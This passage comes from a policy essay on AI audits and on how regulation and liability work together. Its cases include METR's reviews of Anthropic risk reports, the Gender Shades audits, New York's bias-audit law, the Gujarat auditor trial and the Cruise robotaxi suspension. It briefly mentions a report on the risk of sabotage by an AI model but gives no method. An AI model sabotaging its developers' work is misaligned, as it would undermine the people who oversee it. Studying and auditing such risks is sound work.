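Earlier reviews had some effect on what Anthropic wrote. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a revised version in March and expected the public version to follow that revision. In May, METR (2026) found that another risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Neither review shows that Anthropic trained or released any model differently.

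It is also hard to tell whether METR's November findings changed anything. In the week they came out, Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's staff had been asking about the subject inside the company since August, so they may have influenced the decision before publication. A dated record of the company's internal estimates would help show whether they did.

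### Naming companies in public

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The researchers found these errors without access to the companies' models or data, which shows that outside auditors can find some faults if they choose the right test.

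Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
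| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The researchers had sent them the results before publication, which gave them time to prepare a response. No regulator or fine was involved, and the case is some of the best evidence that an audit can change an AI product.

The comparison is limited because nobody measured Amazon's and Kairos's products at the time of the first audit. They may have been worse to begin with, or may also have improved, but by less. The companies in the first audit also knew what kind of photograph the auditors would use. Microsoft's software might make few mistakes with official portraits and many more with blurred pictures from a street camera. To find out, the auditors would have needed a second set of photographs that the companies had never seen.

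Publicity also worked unusually well here because anyone can understand a product that fails on one woman in three, the companies were famous, and engineers could improve the results with better training data. Bad publicity puts less pressure on a recruitment firm that few people have heard of. A lower error rate also doesn't settle whether a product should exist. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the function that guessed people's gender.

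### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, tried to make this kind of publicity routine. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group*

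If the CV software shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it might show that the software shortlists fewer women. But the auditor need not find out that career gaps are the reason, and would not test how the software treats disabled people. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under discrimination law.

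In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiter reviews the rankings can decide that the law doesn't apply, and need not tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, which is the problem the study is named for.

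Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools it covered until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they help explain why so few reports appeared.

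The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible department waited for complaints, and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's helpline failed to direct most of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools to the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

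Both reviews covered the same companies, so a difference in the sample cannot explain the gap. The 17 cases are only potential violations, and some employers might have had a good defence. Even so, an employer that ignored the law had little reason to expect a penalty, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $500.

New York's experience is better evidence of whether employers commission audits than of what audits do. Nobody has compared hiring before and after the 18 published reports, so the law may or may not have made the audited tools fairer. The small number of reports does show that a duty to audit achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks.

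### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial run with the regulator in 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new audit system and left the rest with the old one.

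| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The experimenters, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Checks on the auditor | Few | Repeat measurements at randomly chosen plants |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the difference.

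Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could already punish severe violations, so accurate reports put those plants at risk of punishment.

A second trial by the same researchers, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), more than doubled how often the regulator's own staff inspected plants, but pollution hardly fell. The regulator had already been using its judgement to find the worst offenders, and the extra visits went mostly to plants that were not polluting enough to face serious penalties. More checking alone achieved less than better incentives for the people who reported.

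Writers on AI audits cite the first trial because random assignment rules out many other explanations and the trial measured both the auditors' honesty and the pollution. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw on it in *Outsider Oversight*, which proposes a system of third-party AI audits. The Illinois law lets developers choose and pay their auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did.

The result transfers better to some AI audits than to others. An impact ratio is much like a pollution reading because a second auditor can recalculate it from the same records. New York also has many employers to compare. Claims about biological weapons have no such settled test, so it is much harder to tell a false report from an honest disagreement. There are also few frontier developers and few people qualified to audit them, so a lottery might keep choosing among the same handful of firms.

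The trial changed how auditors were chosen, the source and size of their fee, the repeat checks and the bonus all at once, so its results don't show which change mattered most. A government that copied only the central fund and still let companies choose their auditors might get much less benefit.

Bond ratings provide separate evidence on how payment affects assessors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied what happened when the rating agency Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1974, a switch its rival Moody's had already made. Before the change, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, and afterwards the difference disappeared. This was not a randomised trial, but Standard & Poor's ratings rose most where the agency had the most to gain from a satisfied client.

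There are several alternatives to having companies pay their auditors directly, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial ties. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

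| Who pays | Who could choose the auditor | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, through a levy | A regulator or a lottery | Auditors may hope for other work from the same companies |
| Taxpayers | A public agency | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Insurers | The insurer | Little interest in harm that the policy excludes |
| Customers or investors | A buyers' association | Buyers may not care about harm to other people |
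| Charitable donors | The auditor itself | The company can refuse access |

METR's work illustrates the last row. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models. METR also lists access and usage credits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially or operationally. But METR cannot study frontier developers unless they give it access. As in its OpenAI investigation, it acknowledged that criticism might affect its future access. A legal right of access, such as the one in Illinois, would reduce that dependence more than a change in who pays.

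Auditors can also depend on a company for their career prospects. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, so readers can take the conflict into account, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Audit-washing

Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that a weak audit can make a harmful system look acceptable, just as misleading environmental claims can make a polluting company look green. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, cite research that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, so companies have a motive to pay for an outside firm's name, even on a weak audit.

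Critics often cite HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. In January 2021, the company announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness. The audit covered one use, a ready-made test for early-career candidates, and the auditors relied mainly on documents and interviews. A customer who read only the announcement could easily have thought the auditors had tested all of HireVue's products.

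Gujarat is the strongest evidence for the charge that audits give false reassurance. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who gave such reassurance on a large scale, and the regulator received it as fact. New York is weaker evidence because the main problem there was that outsiders could find hardly any audits. Few employers there seem to have used a favourable audit to win public trust, though one can still accuse the law itself of creating an appearance of protection.

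METR's reviews don't fit the charge well. METR depended on Anthropic for access, yet it said publicly that one risk report did not support its own conclusion and that another might have missed a threshold. It also stated at the top of its November assessment how much Anthropic had redacted. The reviews could still mislead people who hear only that outsiders have examined Anthropic, and a developer with more to hide could have refused METR access.

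Whether an audit deserves suspicion depends largely on who picked the auditor, whether the auditor could see the relevant evidence, and whether anyone can repeat the work. Readers can't learn any of this from the word "independent" on a report.

### Trials that could settle it

New York could run a trial much like Gujarat's. The city would let half the employers in the trial choose their auditors, assign auditors to the other half by lottery, and have a second team recalculate the impact ratios from the original records. If auditors chosen by employers overstated fairness in 30% of cases and assigned auditors did so in 10%, about 62 employers in each half would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The city would first have to decide which employers the law covers, because otherwise employers with the worst tools could leave the trial by declaring themselves exempt.

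If the two groups of auditors proved equally accurate, there would be much less reason to change who pays them, and regulators could concentrate on access and skill instead.

There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, but two teams could audit the same company without seeing each other's work. Suppose the first team finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all problems, there are about 20, of which the two teams found 16 and missed 4. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. One advantage of this method over planting flaws is that it uses real problems.

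Repeat audits would also show whether companies act on audit findings. For each finding, the company could publish what it changed and when, and a different auditor could test the fix a year later with cases the company had not seen. Details that might help attackers could go to a regulator instead.

Companies improve their products for many reasons, so regulators would also need a comparison group. A law could phase in its audits by lottery, with half of the companies starting in the first year and the rest in the second. Independent testers would measure the products of both groups at the start and again after a year. If the audited companies did not improve more than the others in that time, the audits probably did not change their conduct, even if the auditors found many faults.

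## Do preventive and reactive mechanisms strengthen or weaken each other?

In Gujarat, honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the plants they exposed. But the prospect of lawsuits can undermine audits. A company has a reason to look for a lenient auditor if a favourable audit would protect it in court, and it may prefer not to be audited at all if an unfavourable audit would help its opponents.

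### Two firms

Suppose two firms sell software that could harm people, and thorough testing would cost each firm $2 million. Testing would prevent $1 million of expected harm at the first firm and $6 million at the second. If a regulator cannot tell the firms apart and requires both to test, the firms spend $4 million and prevent $7 million of expected harm, a net gain of $3 million.

Under liability alone, each firm decides for itself whether to test. The first never does, because testing costs $2 million and could save it at most $1 million in damages. The second tests if it expects to pay for more than a third of the $6 million in harm it causes. The net gain is then $4 million, more than under the rule. But if victims can trace and win compensation for less than a third of the harm, neither firm tests, the gain is zero, and the rule is better.

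Adding liability to the rule would achieve nothing here, because both firms already do all the available testing. It would make a difference if a cheaper test existed. Suppose a basic test costs $0.5 million and prevents $0.8 million of harm at the first firm and $3 million at the second. The table shows the net gain in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Firms pay for 10% of harm | 40% | 60% | 80% |
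|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Thorough testing required of both | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Basic test required, plus liability | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

At 60%, combining the rule with liability works best. The rule makes the first firm run the basic test, and liability makes the second go beyond it. At 80%, liability alone produces the same result, so the rule is redundant. At 10%, liability changes nothing, and the regulator should require thorough testing.

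Shavell proved a general version of this result. When firms sometimes escape payment, but not too often, the best policy combines liability with a lower requirement than the regulator would set without liability. In his numerical example, firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the regulator should require each firm to spend about $86 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of being sued, it should require only $70, because most will choose to spend more. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of being sued, no firm would exceed the requirement, so the regulator should set it at $86 again, and liability adds nothing.

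Regulation can also improve detection. In the earlier case without a basic test, suppose the second firm pays for only 25% of the harm it causes, so neither firm tests. If a record-keeping rule costs each firm $200,000 and raises that share to 40%, the second firm will test. The net gain is $3.6 million, more than from requiring both firms to test. The regulator needs to know which records a victim would need, but not which firm is dangerous.

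### When a combination helps

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (working paper 1987, journal article 1990), give a different reason for combining regulation with liability. They assume that firms can pay and that victims always sue, but that firms do not know how much care a court will expect. A firm that is only slightly unsure takes more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra care greatly reduces its risk of losing in court. A firm that is very unsure takes too little, because extra care hardly changes its chances. A minimum requirement therefore helps when firms are very unsure but does harm when they are only slightly unsure. This suggests that the combination suits new kinds of AI better than familiar products for which courts have settled what care means.

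Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects to both arguments. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, the regulator could simply require the right amount of care, making liability unnecessary. In Shavell's model, courts could raise damages to make up for harm that goes unpunished. If firms pay for a quarter of the harm they cause, a court could award four times the loss, and the second firm in the example would test without any rule. This works only if courts know how much harm goes unpunished and firms can afford the larger awards.

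Schmitz finds that combining regulation and liability can still help when some firms are rich and others poor. The rule then sets the level of care for firms with little to lose in a lawsuit, while liability leads richer firms to take more care than the rule requires. AI developers vary in this way, from recruitment firms with twenty employees to some of the world's largest companies. A regulator that could set a separate requirement for poorer firms would not need to apply both mechanisms to the same firm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also argues for combining the two when money cannot fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury.

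### Models of AI regulation

Recent models add features of AI that the older ones leave out. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. In the earlier example, $2 million of testing cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. A developer that thinks the chances are only 0.5% and 0.1% expects testing to save $0.4 million, so it skips the testing even if it would have to pay for any harm in full.

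Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator require a trial on a limited number of users when the risk is uncertain enough, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the product. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome even without liability. In an earlier version, revised in January 2024, they had found that neither approval nor testing was enough alone, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap. The newer policy makes approval depend on the test. It also assumes that the regulator judges the risk correctly, which supporters of liability doubt.

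In other models, the two mechanisms serve different purposes. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers a bank that gets a new model before attackers do and can use it to find holes in its own software. Liability gives the bank a reason to use the time that early access provides, so a longer head start calls for at least as much liability. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find that liability can deal well with ordinary accidents but cannot produce the right research into preventing extreme ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds that a model provider may pass its liability on to business customers through higher fees, in which case nobody invests more in safety.

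None of these models measures what companies do, and their conclusions vary with what they assume about regulators' knowledge and developers' wealth.

### Approval as a defence

How well preventive and reactive mechanisms work together also depends on whether satisfying the regulator protects a company in court. For most products, compliance is useful evidence of care but does not decide the case. Medical devices in the United States are a partial exception. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device cleared through the easier 510(k) route. Most AI devices use that route, so patients can usually still sue the maker of X-ray software, for example.

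The distinction makes some sense, because a jury has less reason to second-guess a thorough review than a comparison with an older product. But even a thorough review happens before most of the evidence from the product's use is available.

Lawmakers can also create a *safe harbour*, which protects companies that meet stated conditions. Venable's *State AI Laws Continue Evolving in 2025* (2025) describes a narrow one in Utah for businesses that tell people throughout a conversation that they are dealing with AI. Anyone can check whether a business has done this, but checking whether a frontier model is safe is much harder.

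### Safe harbours for certified developers

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy at the White House, proposed a much broader safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Certification would be voluntary, and victims could not sue a certified developer over customers' misuse of its models unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would still be liable for their own use of models, so the safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.

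Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI. He writes that only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the US vaccine-injury programme. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left some vaccine makers and day-care providers unable to buy insurance. A safe harbour could keep useful products on the market when courts might wrongly punish a careful company.

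The main objection to immunity is that it removes a firm's reason to do more than the certifier requires. Weil makes this point about rules in general. In the two-firm example, suppose firms pay for 60% of harm and certification requires the basic test. Without immunity, the second firm tests thoroughly and the net gain is $4.3 million. With full immunity, it runs only the basic test and the net gain falls to $2.8 million. The safe harbour removes the incentive for thorough testing that made the combination better than either mechanism alone.

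Victims of misuse also lose the defendant most able to pay, since a fraudster may have no money. Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. That is a serious threat, but a commission might hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits at once. It could instead require each certifier to deposit money, and use that money to compensate victims if the certifier was careless.

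Weaker protection from liability leaves developers with more incentive to prevent harm. A court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes capping the damages that certified developers pay, on the model of the US law for nuclear accidents. A cap still gives developers a reason to prevent smaller accidents, but does little to make them prevent larger ones.

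Legislators have so far moved cautiously. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described plans by Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, to revive proposals in several states to offer legal protection in exchange for certification. California's final law made audits relevant evidence instead of granting immunity. Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia is studying the idea and that two members of Congress have drafted a federal licensing scheme for auditors.

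### Audit reports as evidence

Suppose an auditor tells the CV firm that its software penalises career gaps. If the firm fixes the fault and keeps the results, the report will help it in court, but if it ignores the finding, a rejected applicant can use the report to show that the firm knew about the fault. Making audits available as evidence therefore gives companies a strong reason to act on them.

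It also gives companies a reason to avoid learning about faults or recording them. Cybersecurity offers some evidence of this. For a 2023 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers, worried about later lawsuits, often limited what investigators put in writing and sometimes told them not to write a report at all. The interviews do not measure how often this happens, but a company without written findings will find it harder to prevent the next breach.

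AI developers have even more control over the evidence, because they decide what their systems log. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor. Making the developer pay for the AI's errors works well if the records can separate those errors from a patient's failure to follow advice. Otherwise, it may be impossible to give both the developer and the patient the right incentives. A developer can also design its product to leave records that favour the developer.

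In the two-firm example, if fear of lawsuits led the second firm to keep fewer records, and the share of harm it paid for fell from 40% to 25%, it would stop testing. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by specifying which logs companies must keep. They can also reward companies for looking for problems. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty when a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. Victims can still sue for the harm.

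### The Cruise robotaxis

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows how these mechanisms can work on one system from approval to withdrawal. It needed permission from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let it operate without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission let it charge fares, at first only at night in part of the city. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed paid rides across the city at any hour, although the fire department had complained that driverless cars were obstructing its crews. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

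The pedestrian collision described earlier followed on 2 October. The car's software classified the crash as a side impact and steered towards the roadside, dragging the woman. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day, played a video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that about 100 employees had already known about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find a plan to deceive them.

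The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

| Who acted | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Permit | Suspension after about three weeks |
| Federal road safety regulator | Recall powers and crash reporting | Software recall of 950 cars; $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports |
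| Public Utilities Commission | Duty to inform the commission | $112,500 penalty |
| US Justice Department | Criminal law on false reports | $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution |
| Injured pedestrian | Liability | Settlement, which press reports put at $8 million to $12 million |
| GM | Control of funding | End of the robotaxi business, announced in December 2024 |

The permits did not prevent the injury, but they let the DMV take the cars off the road without waiting for a court. The public penalties, about $2.1 million in total, mostly punished Cruise for what it had failed to disclose and were trivial beside the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the business. Liability compensated the pedestrian, and the recall dealt with the software. GM cited cost and growing competition when it closed the service, so the suspension was probably only part of the cause.

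The rules for automated vehicles still combine these mechanisms in 2026. California has kept its permits, and a state law that applies from July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the DMV evidence before anyone is hurt. The federal government still doesn't approve cars before sale, and in June 2025 it gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 goes further by requiring authorisation before use, making it a crime to withhold safety information, and providing for inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame. The British government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

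### Duplicate duties

Overlap between authorities helped in the Cruise case because one agency had information that the DMV had not been given. But authorities can also request the same documents without learning anything new. Suppose one check finds 60% of faults. A second, equally good and fully independent check would find 60% of the remaining faults, for a total of 84%. If the second assessor only rereads the first one's test file, the total may stay at 60% while the cost doubles.

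Regulators can avoid much of this waste by sharing records and dividing up the questions. One could check the CV software's training data while another examines what employers do with its rankings. If every authority accepted a single test file, they would avoid even more waste, but they would all miss the same faults.

### Comparisons that could settle it

Researchers could learn more by comparing places or industries that use different combinations of the two mechanisms. Suppose software causes 10 harmful errors per 1,000 uses with neither mechanism, 7 with preventive rules alone and 8 with liability alone. If the effects simply add up, using both would leave 5 errors. Fewer than 5 would mean that the mechanisms strengthen each other, and more than 5 would mean that they partly weaken each other. Using both could still be justified if 6 errors remained, provided the extra protection was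 worth the cost.

Comparing states is a poor way to study frontier developers, because a company that changes a model to comply with Illinois law will probably sell the same model in Texas. Medical devices are more promising, because the Supreme Court's 2008 decision removed most liability for one group of devices and left it in place for those cleared through 510(k). In states whose courts had previously allowed claims over both groups, researchers could compare how the safety of each group changed after the decision.

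Europe will provide another comparison, because its new product liability rules take effect about 20 months before the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products. During those months, the new liability rules will apply without the new preventive duties. AI will also change a lot in that time, so researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar products in countries that are late to adopt the liability rules.

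In each comparison, the same independent team should look for harm in the same way everywhere, because companies that fear lawsuits may report less harm without being any safer. The team should also measure what share of the faults it finds appear in the companies' own records. If that share is lower where victims can use audit reports in court, fear of lawsuits is probably discouraging companies from looking for faults or recording them.
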